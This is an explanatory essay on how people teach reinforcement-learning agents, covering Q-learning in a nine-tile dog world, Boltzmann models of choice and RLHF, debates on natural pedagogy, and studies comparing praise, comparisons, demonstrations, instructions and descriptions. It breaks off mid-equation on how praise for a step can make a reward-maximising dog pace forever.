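# How people teach learning agents: what cognitive psychology and human-computer interaction contribute

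## What it means for a person to teach a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the textbook case, a programmer writes a rule that calculates the reward as a number, and the agent learns alone. In other systems, a person takes part by praising a robot, moving its arm, showing it the task, telling it what to do, or picking the better of two answers from a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) trace the idea of a person teaching a machine to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one could teach a machine like a child, by pointing things out and naming them, and to John McCarthy's early proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told.

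When a program learns from a person, that person is its teacher, even if they don't know it is learning from them. The program's designer has to decide what the person's signals mean. This is partly a question about people, so cognitive psychology and human-computer interaction can help answer it.

### A dog, a path and a house

A very small world is enough to fix the basic terms. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a cartoon dog to reach a house by staying on a path and keeping out of a garden. The yard has nine tiles:

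| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | path | path | house |
| Centre | path | garden | garden |
| Bottom | path (start) | garden | garden |

The dog's *state* is the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are steps up, down, left or right to a neighbouring tile. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and its owner wants a policy that takes it up, up, right, right.

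A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose that entering the house earns 10, stepping onto a garden tile earns −5, and every other step earns 0. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, a reward two steps away for 81%, and so on. With γ = 0, the dog would still avoid the garden but would have no reason to walk towards the house until it was one step away.

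The *action value*, Q, puts these together. It is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of behaving as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state the dog reaches by taking the action, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. From the start tile, stepping up is worth 7.29, because the house is three further steps away (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10). Stepping right is worth about 0.90, because the dog receives a penalty of 5 for entering the garden and its best continuation is to go back to the start and take the path. An agent that knows every action value can follow a simple policy of choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

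The agent seldom knows them at the outset. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it begins with guesses and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. If every value starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the value of the last step rises to 5 the first time the dog enters the house, and the earlier steps gain nothing. On the second successful walk, the value of the step before it rises to 2.25. The house doesn't affect the value of the first step until the dog has completed the path three times and set out on a fourth walk. Such slow learning is manageable with nine tiles but harder with a robot arm, and Najar and Chetouani give this slowness, along with the dangers of free exploration, as reasons for bringing in a teacher.

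### When the signal comes from a person

An owner can praise the first step up from the start tile as soon as the dog takes it. This saves a lot of time, but it also changes the nature of the signal.

The reward function returns the same number for the same step, however often the dog repeats it. An owner watches the dog with a target policy in mind and responds to its whole history, so she may praise the first correct step warmly and the fiftieth hardly at all. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, formally describes the teacher as having a strategy that uses everything that has happened so far to choose a feedback rule. The rule assigns a number from −1 to +1 to each action in each state.

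The learner can then treat that number in two ways. A reward-maximising learner uses it as R in the equations above and tries to collect as much of it as it can. An action-signalling learner treats it as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind, and shifts its belief towards the policies under which this teacher would have given this feedback. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents rewarded it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed the first kind of learning. Many algorithms are built on the same assumption, but people teaching the cartoon dog mostly gave feedback that suits an action-signalling learner.

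Praise and blame are only a small part of what a teacher can offer. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* (Gärdenfors, 2017) orders intentional teaching into five levels: approval and disapproval, drawing attention, demonstrating, communicating concepts, and explaining how concepts are related. An ordinary reward function corresponds only to the first. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues) sorts the signals robots learn from into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings, with natural language spanning all four.

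### Choices as evidence, and RLHF

Rankings need an extra assumption. If the owner watches two recorded walks and prefers the one along the path to the one through the flowerbeds, the learner has a choice and no number. To get from the choice to a reward function, engineers usually assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often, though not always. For two options A and B,

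P(A chosen over B) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

where R is the reward that the person's own, hidden reward function gives to each option and β says how reliably the person chooses by it. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 2, the person chooses the better option 88% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the better option wins almost every time.

Najar and Chetouani give the same expression, without β, as a rule an agent can use to pick its own actions, and call it softmax. Applied to people, it makes the fairly strong psychological claim that mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows and that the person has no other purpose in choosing. A teacher who picks the most informative example instead of the highest-scoring one breaks this rule. Only the product of β and the reward difference affects the probability, so we cannot tell from choices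 alone whether a person is careful but cares a little or is careless but cares a lot.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of this assumption. In the usual version for language models, developers have a model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is best. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the recorded choices are probable under a formula like the one above. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well, normally with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The final policy learns from predictions of what raters would have preferred, not from rewards they give it directly, and most of those predictions concern answers that no rater has seen.

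### Teaching and stepping in

An owner who carries her dog from the garden to the door has assisted it without teaching it. Tomorrow it will head for the flowerbeds again. The difference between assisting and teaching shows when the person leaves. Ho and colleagues made this explicit in their 2015 dog task by telling participants that each dog should learn to reach the house independently and, in one experiment, that the dog would then be tested on its own.

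Biologists and psychologists define teaching differently. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) describes a functional definition, common in biology, in which a knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour in the presence of a naive one, at some disadvantage to itself or at least without immediate benefit, and the naive one learns more easily as a result. Many psychologists instead define teaching by intention: the teacher means to help someone learn. The functional definition covers ants and meerkats without requiring any judgement about their intentions, but it excludes failed lessons, which the intentional definition includes.

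Baraka and colleagues' definition of teaching requires that the robot's performance improve because of the interaction, but the person need not intend to teach. Under that definition, the same act can be assistance or teaching, depending on the software. A driver who briefly takes the controls of a robotic wheelchair is only steering if the chair just obeys her. If the chair also stores her movement as a correction and changes its policy, she has taught it something, perhaps something she did not mean to teach.

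Human teachers can find it hard to resist taking over from the learner, and Brandl and colleagues count this restraint among the things a person needs to teach at all. An interface that makes taking over easy therefore encourages help that may not improve the learner.

### What the two disciplines supply

Cognitive psychology contributes models of how teachers and pupils reason about each other, and experiments that can distinguish between those models. In the cartoon dog study, which is typical, Ho and colleagues described two kinds of learner mathematically, looked for a task in which the same feedback would lead them to behave differently, and then checked which learner people's feedback was suited to teaching. The task had to involve a sequence of steps, like the path, because the two learners would behave alike in a task with a single decision, such as pressing a particular lever once.

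Human-computer interaction researchers study the teaching session itself. They measure workload (how much effort and strain the teaching takes), usability (whether people can do what they want with the controls they have) and mental models (what the teacher believes about how the learner perceives, learns and decides). Then they change the interface and measure again. An owner who thinks the dog can see the whole yard will teach it differently from one who knows that it senses only the tile under its feet. If an owner's belief is wrong, showing her what the dog senses may help more than a better algorithm.

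In practice, cognitive psychology and human-computer interaction overlap. Participants in the 2015 study gave feedback on a continuous scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats". The instructions told them that equal distances from the midpoint were equally good or bad. Adding up praise and blame makes sense only if people read the scale that way, so the psychological conclusion depended on the interface design, and the experimenters asked further questions to check it.

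### Natural pedagogy and its critics

Psychologists got the idea that feedback might be a message partly from a theory about infants, which the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely set out in *Natural pedagogy* (2009). Much of what a culture knows is hard to learn just by watching. A child who watches an adult use a tool, for example, often cannot see which movements matter or why. On their account, human communication is specifically adapted to pass on such knowledge, and infants come prepared to receive it. Infants are sensitive to ostensive signals, such as eye contact, which mark a communication as addressed to them. After such a signal, they expect the adult to refer to something, and they tend to take what they learn as true of a whole kind of thing, not just of the object in front of them.

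Brandl and colleagues judge that the infant evidence for this theory "is not sound". They rely on a longer critique by one of them, *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* (Heyes, 2016). Heyes examines whether each supposed component of the theory is real, whether it is a genetic adaptation, and whether it evolved for teaching. She accepts that infants attend to eye contact, like responses that promptly follow their own actions, and prefer the high-pitched speech that adults use with them. She mainly disputes that these traits evolved for teaching. Newly hatched bobwhite quail also approach a call more readily if it has answered their own cries, which suggests that the liking for prompt responses serves social bonding. Infants may like high-pitched speech just because they hear it better.

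Some of the experiments also have problems. In a well-known one, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching a box with her forehead. They copied this more often when her hands were free than when a blanket covered them, as if they had inferred that using the head mattered. Heyes cites a later study in which the adult also wore the blanket during the play beforehand, so that the infants were used to it. The difference disappeared, and distraction by the blanket would explain both results.

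The replication evidence is also unfavourable. A 2008 experiment found that nine-month-olds remembered what an object was after an adult had addressed them and pointed at it, but remembered where it was after she had only reached for it. *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, by Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues, reports two preregistered attempts to reproduce this result, the second with changes agreed with one of the original researchers. Both failed, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no effect. Another claim is that infants follow an adult's gaze only after an ostensive signal. The replication atlas entry in FORRT's *Is ostension any more than attention?* lists a successful conceptual replication of a study that found gaze following did not depend on such a signal.

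The claim of an inherited adaptation specifically for being taught now looks weaker than it did in 2009, though the theory still has defenders. In *For the record*, Csibra and Senju republished a reply to critics of the gaze-following work, and a review, *The development of social learning*, still presents the infant studies as support. Brandl and colleagues propose instead that children learn to teach by taking part in teaching, using general abilities such as attention, self-control and reinforcement learning.

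Most of what matters for teachable machines holds whether the way people teach and learn from each other comes from evolution or upbringing. Engineers determine a program's readiness to be taught. The experiments on rewards, punishments and demonstrations measure what adult teachers do and what they expect of a pupil, and adults can expect a pupil to read their intentions wherever that habit came from. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that children and adults in industrialised societies often represent their pupils' mental states when they teach. Fitting a reward model to comparisons and measuring workload also do not depend on any claim about newborns.

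The dispute does affect how widely a result applies. Brandl and colleagues report an experiment in which American caregivers teaching a game took the lead, guiding and praising the child, while caregivers in Vanuatu tended to divide the task with the child and let the child learn by joining in. If teaching is largely a learned practice, an algorithm tuned to the habits of American online workers may misinterpret teachers who grew up with a different practice.

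## Choosing how people may teach: rewards, corrections, demonstrations or words

A designer has to decide which signals a learner will accept before deciding how to interpret them. In most experiments on human teaching, researchers choose these signals in advance. If they give participants only a praise button, they can learn how people use it but not whether people would have wanted it.

### What people suggest when they can suggest anything

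In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 online workers to write down how they would help a robot learn better, instead of giving them buttons to teach with. The workers watched recordings of two simulated robots in training. A cleaning robot was learning, by Q-learning, to cross a grid of 64 tiles, clear two patches of dirt, avoid vases and leave by the exit. A robot arm was learning to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. Each recording had three parts, from early, middle and late in training. The workers responded after each part, producing 204 free-text answers.

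From these answers the researchers built a framework called TOSS, after its four parts: triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. The signals are the acts of teaching themselves, and they fell into five kinds:

- evaluative feedback, such as praising the cleaning robot when it turns towards the dirt
- corrective advice, which changes something the robot has just tried, such as slowing the arm down and limiting its sideways movement
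- demonstration, such as putting the robot behind the medication and pushing
- information, such as a map of the dirt and the furniture
- deliberate silence, for instance to find out whether the robot can manage alone

Robot engineers already build most of these channels, so it is reassuring that people suggested them without being prompted. However, the participants had first read a plain-language introduction to interactive robot learning, which may have given some of them ideas.

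A trigger is something the robot does that prompts the teacher to act. Hilpert and colleagues found that people judged the robot's behaviour in three ways: whether it was a regular pattern or a one-off, whether it was good or bad, and whether the standard was the robot's own past or the demands of the task. The choice of standard matters a good deal when interpreting praise. If a robot arm that used to miss the box now clips its corner, it has improved but still fails the task. One teacher might praise it and another scold it, though both saw the same movement and want the same result.

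Objectives are what the teacher hopes to change. Some participants wanted the robot to move differently, for example more slowly or without going back over clean floor, even if it was already reaching its goal. Others cared about results, such as clearing the nearest dirt first or not breaking vases. In a third group of answers, people wanted the robot to know facts, such as where the vases were or what the medication was for. This assumes that the robot can store facts. The cleaning robot had only a table of action values, one for each action on each tile, so somebody would have to translate "the vase is by the door" into numbers before the robot could use it.

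The strategies are broader plans for the whole course of teaching. Many participants acted as coaches and reacted to what the robot did. Some preferred to add sensors, a gripper or a better learning algorithm to the robot. Others would have redesigned the task, with fewer vases or more varied practice. Some would have left the robot to explore by itself, and some saw no need to intervene because it seemed to have mastered the task. An interface that accepts only praise and blame can't take suggestions for redesigning the task. Hilpert and colleagues suspect that teachers coach until they think the robot can't improve any further that way, and then turn to changing the robot or the task. They compare this with a previous study in which people tended to give evaluative feedback earlier and demonstrations later.

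The study's main weakness is that participants wrote about how they would teach a robot but never taught one. The researchers wanted answers from people who were not busy compensating for a robot's faults. However, a suggestion such as "Use a better learning algorithm" is easy to write and hard to carry out, and we don't know what the same people would have done with a robot that responded to them. One researcher did most of the coding of the answers, though colleagues reviewed it and 26 people checked the framework at a workshop. The written format also makes it hard to distinguish demonstrations from verbal instructions. A participant who describes how to push the medication has in effect given a verbal instruction, even if the coding treats it as a demonstration. The study is therefore better evidence that teachers have varied aims than that they would use any particular channel.

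### How much a single response can convey

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compare channels by first counting the responses open to the teacher. The table applies this count to the cartoon dog's four-step walk from the start tile to the house, assuming that each step could go in any of four directions. It also gives each count in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one response if all were equally likely.

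| Signal | Possible responses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down for one walk | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two walks | 2 | 1 |
| Marking which steps of a walk were good | 2⁴ = 16 | 4 |
| Ranking four walks | 4! = 24 | 4.6 |
| Demonstrating a walk | 4⁴ = 256 | 8 |

The gap in information between a demonstration and a thumbs-up grows with the length of the task. A 50-step demonstration could carry up to 100 bits, while a thumbs-up for the same 50 steps still carries one bit.

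These figures are upper limits. No owner would ever show most of the 256 walks, so a real demonstration is less informative than the count suggests. The information may also be about the wrong thing. A walk along the path shows that the path is good, but not whether stepping on the flowers is a minor fault or a disaster. The owner's choice between two bad walks, one that crosses the garden and one that never arrives, gives only one bit of information, but it bears directly on how bad stepping on the flowers is.

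### What each kind of response costs the teacher

Koppol and colleagues then studied the people doing the teaching. Each of the 144 participants tried four ways of teaching in one of two tasks. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander. They landed it themselves with the keyboard, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a recorded landing, chose the better of two recordings, and moved a slider to mark the best part of one. The other half worked with photo captions. They typed a caption, judged one, chose between two, and marked the parts of the photo that best justified a caption.

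Marking the best part did badly on nearly every measure. In both tasks, people rated it the most effortful, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and it took them the longest. Demonstrating was among the easiest to use, although it has by far the most possible responses and the researchers had expected usability to fall as that number rose. They suggest this is because a person landing a spacecraft doesn't consider every possible flight before pressing a key.

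In the lander task, choosing between two clips took longer than flying the lander or giving a thumbs-up, and people were less confident in their choices, although designers often choose comparisons because they seem easy for people. Watching two clips instead of one may explain some of this. Even so, people ranked comparing second of the four methods in both tasks, behind demonstrating for the lander and behind the thumbs-up for captions. Demonstrating by typing a caption came third, so the popularity of demonstration depends on the task.

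One measure of mental load conflicted with the others. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the assumption that people react more slowly under heavier load. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking parts of the photograph, which they rated the hardest activity. Koppol and colleagues think this may be because marking took longer, which gave people more chances to attend to the circle. The claim that marking is mentally demanding therefore rests on people's own reports and how long they took to do it.

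The study measured confidence but did not check whether the marks, choices and landings were any good. The researchers expect tired or overloaded teachers to give worse data, and earlier research supports this, but they did not test it. They also chose the simplest version of each method. Flying a lander with four keys is much easier than guiding a robot arm with seven joints, and marking a stretch of video is different from pushing a robot's arm to a better position, though their scheme puts both in the same category.

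### Learning one reward function from several signals

A designer could accept several signals at once, since each can be evidence about the same hidden reward function. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten simulated environments, mainly walking robots and road traffic. The teacher was a program standing in for a person, with access to the true rewards and to expert policies. It produced six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. Each description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions.

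The researchers needed a common form for such different signals. For ratings and descriptions, they fitted a reward model directly to the numbers. They turned all other feedback into comparisons and used the Boltzmann formula. A correction counted as better than the behaviour it corrected, and a demonstration as better than random behaviour. They fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback, using 10,000 recorded stretches or groups for each, and then trained policies on the results.

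Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, in many environments. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added random errors to the feedback, while ratings and comparisons were affected more.

A reward model that closely matched the true rewards did not always train a good policy. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the policy was disappointing despite a close match. Some policies for a humanoid performed nearly as well as an expert, even though the reward model matched poorly. A designer comparing ways of teaching therefore has to train the learner and watch it act, because the reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well the learner will perform.

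Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in a second version gave uncertain predictions less weight. On a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than the six kinds did on average, and sometimes did worse. Early trials suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds would work better than combining all six. Adding another kind of feedback therefore doesn't always improve results, at least with these simple ways of combining them.

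None of this feedback came from people, which limits what a designer can learn from the ranking. People could hardly assign accurate reward values to thousands of groups of joint angles, so the success of descriptions shows only how useful such information would be if somebody had it. The comparison also gave each method the same number of items, not the same amount of a teacher's time. A person would find it tedious to give ten thousand thumbs-ups and nearly impossible to give ten thousand demonstrations.

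### Instructions and descriptions

People can describe the world much more naturally in words than in reward values, and they can also say what to do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) separates these two uses of language. In its example, a guide knows which mushrooms are good and a forager doesn't. An *instruction* names an action to take, such as "pick that one", while a *description* gives information about the reward function, such as "green ones are tasty".

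In their game, a mushroom is green, red or blue, and spotted, plain or striped, which makes nine kinds. Green adds 2 points, red adds 0 and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1, a plain cap adds 0 and stripes subtract 1. Suppose the forager faces three mushrooms: a spotted red one (worth 1), a spotted blue one (−1) and a striped red one (−1). If the guide tells him to take the spotted red one, he scores 1. No single true description does as well. If he is told that spots are good, he still has to guess between two spotted mushrooms. If he is told that green is good, he learns nothing about this patch, and a random pick scores −0.33 on average.

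Now suppose that the forager goes on alone to other patches, each with three different kinds of mushroom drawn at random. The spotted red kind appears in only a third of them. Elsewhere the instruction doesn't apply and he has to guess, so it earns him an average of just 0.25 per new patch. Green mushrooms, which average 2 points, turn up in 64 of the 84 possible patches. Even allowing for bad guesses in the other 20, the description earns him about 1.29 per patch. For a forager who always takes the mushroom that looks best to him, the expected totals are:

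| Patches visited, including the first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 0.95 | 2.24 | 3.52 |

The instruction wins while the guide is present and for one patch afterwards. After that, the description is better, and its lead keeps growing. Sumers and colleagues refer to the number of patches as the *horizon*, H, and use it as a measure of the learner's autonomy. A helpful speaker chooses the utterance u with the highest average value over the horizon:

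U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

U_present is the listener's expected reward in the visible patch after hearing u, and U_future is the expected reward in an unknown patch. At H = 1 only U_present counts, and U_future increasingly dominates as H grows. When only three mushrooms are visible, a single description often picks out the best one, so instructions usually have a smaller advantage in a visible patch than in the example above. This advantage grows with the number of options.

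People seem to follow this logic. In an online experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing their advice from menus of instructions and descriptions. Some tourists would visit only the visible patch, while others would also visit one or three unknown patches. Of the participants, 96 used both kinds of advice, and they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the visible patch and descriptions for the others. They never learned how the tourists fared, so they were relying on their own sense of what would help.

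### Learning more than the words literally convey

If teachers choose their words this way, a learner can infer more from an instruction than its literal meaning. If the guide is trying to help when telling the forager to "take the spotted red one", then spotted red must be better than both striped red and spotted blue. It follows that spots are better than stripes and red is better than blue. The forager can use both conclusions in a patch with no spotted red mushrooms, where someone who took the words literally could only guess.

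Sumers and colleagues call a listener that reasons in this way *pragmatic*. It considers many possible reward functions w, asks how likely a helpful speaker would be to choose this utterance under each, and shifts its belief accordingly:

P(w | u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The listener doesn't know how far ahead the speaker is thinking, so it sums over possible horizons H. An instruction suggests a shorter horizon than a description does, so the listener draws more cautious conclusions about other patches from an instruction.

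The researchers ran several listeners on the 2,772 pieces of advice from the experiment. The literal listener earned 0.79 points per future patch, two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. A perfect forager would earn 1.75. The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than one that knew which itinerary each participant had seen (0.93), presumably because people didn't follow the itineraries exactly as the model predicts. Advice helped all the listeners when they went on to improve by trial and error. After 25 choices, a learner without advice had lost 12.1 points compared with perfect play, the literal listener 10.2, and the pragmatic listeners between 9.4 and 9.8.

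A learner can do worse by assuming too much about its teacher. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier set of simulations in which the speaker cared only about the visible patch. Listeners who assumed the advice was meant more generally did worse than the listener who took it literally. This is a practical reason to infer the speaker's horizon. A designer who can't do that should at least let teachers indicate whether a remark applies now or always.

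The model's one wrong prediction was that speakers would exaggerate when exaggeration helps, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants regularly preferred the true value. A learner can therefore trust people's descriptions more than the model implies, though these participants had little reason to mislead anyone.

### Telling against showing

Menus remove much of the difficulty of using language. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) instead compared freely typed messages with demonstrations. Participants played an online game in pairs. The learner moved a figure around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Some shapes added a point and others subtracted one, but only the teacher could see which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to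 give the value of all eight kinds of object.

The researchers varied how complicated the rule was. In the simplest version, a single feature determined whether an object was good, so all blue objects might be good. Harder versions combined features, so a teacher might have to convey that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. Language worked better overall, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.045). For example, someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good without considering other features.

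A second experiment, with 284 pairs who finished the game, tested why language worked. Some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or filling. Those who used chat could only describe positions, such as the two objects at the top of the left corner, which didn't help in the next round because everything had moved. Their learners did much worse and, even with the simplest rule, scored fewer points over the game than learners who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level, so most of these teachers taught just by playing well, which they could do without seeing the features. They may have had little reason to do anything else in this game, since Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people who mean to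 teach choose more informative routes in other tasks.

A person and a robot rarely perceive a room in the same way. The instruction "Be careful with the fragile ones" works well only if the learner can recognise fragile things, so it is useless to a robot whose sensors register only distances. For such a robot, demonstrations are safer, even if it takes more of them to convey the rule.

Language can also fail when teacher and learner see the same things. In an earlier experiment, reported in their first *Show or Tell?* paper (2020), Sumers, Ho and Griffiths noticed that many people teaching by chat immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later or never that triangles were worthless. The choice of channel partly decides whether the teacher or the learner does the harder thinking, because a speaker has to guess what the listener doesn't know, while a demonstrator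 can simply act and leave the learner to work out the reasons.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a simulation in which neural networks were both teacher and learner. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones, and language also worked better when teachers were incompetent. These results point in a similar direction to the experiments with people but add only modest support, because the agents invented their own codes, which had neither the ambiguity nor the shared conventions of English.

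### Letting a language model interpret the teacher

The mushroom models assumed that the meaning of each word was already known. Building a learner that understood ordinary speech used to be the obstacle, but language models have made it much easier. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 people without programming experience teach football tactics to a computer. The teachers wore mixed-reality headsets, which added virtual players and a ball to their real surroundings. They moved around as they talked, and a model that processes both images and text turned the recording into a program.

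One tactic was to lure a defender away from a teammate. The teacher runs to the side of the pitch and says that the player should pass if the defender follows and shoot if the defender stays. The teacher needs both the run and the words, because the run shows only one branch of the choice and the words don't specify how far to run or where to stop.

The teachers could then inspect the result as a diagram, watch the computer perform it, and correct it with further narration and gestures. They brought the programs closer to what they had meant and reported that the system was easy to use. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to accept ordinary speech, but the system wrote an explicit program from a list of actions prepared in advance, so it had no reward function to learn. The teachers also needed the corrections, which suggests that a fluent interpreter still misinterprets people often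 enough to need checking.

### A guide to the channels

Koppol and colleagues' measurements support the entries below on the demands that thumbs up or down, comparisons, marking and demonstrations place on teachers, but only for simple on-screen tasks. The entries for corrections and silence are based more on reasoning than on measurement.

| Channel | What it conveys | What it costs the teacher | When to choose it |
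|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and blame | Whether a behaviour was right; one bit for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Little for each signal, but the learner needs many | The teacher recognises good behaviour but can't perform or explain it |
| Choice between two behaviours | Which is better, without a scale | Watching both; slower and less confident than a thumbs-up in the lander task | Both behaviours are passable and the difference is too fine for a thumbs-up |
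| Marking the best part | Where in a long behaviour the success lies | The most effort and frustration of the four methods tested | Recordings are few and long, and the learner can't tell which steps mattered |
| Correction | A better alternative to what the learner just did | Close attention, and enough skill to improve on the attempt | The learner is nearly right |
| Demonstration | A full sequence of good actions, without the reasons | Little if the teacher has the skill and the controls are simple | The rule is simple, or teacher and learner perceive different things |
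| Instruction | The right action in the situation at hand | A few words, repeated in each new situation | The teacher stays to supervise |
| Description | What makes outcomes good or bad, including in situations not yet met | Finding the general rule and guessing what the learner doesn't know | The learner will act alone and shares the teacher's vocabulary |
| Narrated demonstration | Movements together with the conditions for them | Acting and explaining at once | Physical tasks with "if this, then that" rules |
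| Deliberate silence | Very little, unless the learner can tell it from inattention | Almost nothing | Checking whether the learner can manage alone |

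## What people mean by rewards and punishments

A program that already learns from a numerical reward needs almost no changes to learn from praise and blame, because the designer can turn them into numbers and use those as the reward. Many early teachable robots and game characters worked this way. The method assumes that people use rewards as the algorithm does, to score the step the learner has just taken. It also assumes that a learner that gets as much reward as possible will end up doing the task.

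### Praise in a virtual kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) used a video game to test how people use rewards. Eighteen people had to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake on its own. The robot had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could drag the mouse up at any moment to send a positive message, or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1, but they could not tell the robot what to do. Seventeen participants succeeded, although a software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the results cover only 13 people.

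Participants could also click on an object to direct a reward at it. The algorithm treated these object rewards like any others, so the clicks only helped the researchers see what people were trying to communicate. Many people were trying to tell the robot what to do next. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was empty on the shelf, when there was nothing yet to praise.

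A Q-learner applies this kind of hint to the wrong action. Suppose the robot has just turned to face the shelf and a participant rewards the empty bowl with +1, meaning "pick that up next". The algorithm credits the turn, so with the game's learning rate of 0.3, the value of turning rises from 0 to 0.3 and the value of picking up the bowl doesn't change. The instructions may have encouraged these hints, since they described a click on an object as telling the robot "this is what I'm talking about", which could apply to the next step as easily as to the last.

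People also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on blame because it had no visible effect. A Q-learner that receives −1 for picking up the spoon lowers the value of that action but carries on with the spoon in its hand.

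Finally, participants changed how they taught as they formed a mental model of the robot. They gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to fall as the novelty wore off. Participants said that they gave more once they realised that their feedback was working. This increase did not entirely suit the algorithm, since Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Participants also used object rewards less, because they noticed that clicking on an object made no difference.

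### Separate channels for hints, and an undo

In response, the researchers changed the game so that participants could use the right mouse button to point out an object before the robot acted. The robot then tried to choose an action involving that object. The left button still gave ordinary feedback. The researchers also made the robot reverse its last action, where possible, after a negative message, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up.

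In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report that the guidance button led to "significant improvements on several measures" of learning. Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) reached the same conclusion about guidance in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which drew on follow-up studies with 200 people. They also found that interpreting negative feedback differently from positive feedback can make learning more efficient and robust. The undo response, for example, makes the effect of a punishment visible and returns the robot to where it made the mistake, with the bad choice now assigned a lower value.

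A later version of the game included a button just for encouragement. People who had this button used the ordinary reward channel less for encouragement, so at least some of the extra praise had been meant to motivate the robot. The benefit of an undo doesn't show why people praise so much, because a second attempt at the same choice would help the robot whatever its teacher felt.

Even if each purpose has its own button, praise for a step just taken could still be either an incentive or a message that the step was right.

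### How praise can keep a dog out of the house

These two meanings lead to different behaviour when the learner can go round in a loop. For example, the dog in the nine-tile yard might start on the top middle tile, one step from the house. Its owner gives 1 for entering the house, which ends the walk. She takes away 0.5 if the dog steps back along the path, and gives 1 if it then steps forward again. Each response is a sensible comment on the step.

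A reward-maximising dog gets 1 if it goes in. If it steps back and then forward, it loses 0.5 now and gains 1 a step later, which at a discount rate of 0.9 is worth 0.9. The round trip therefore pays 0.4 and leaves the dog where it started, two steps later, free to do the same again. The value V of pacing forever satisfies

V = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × V

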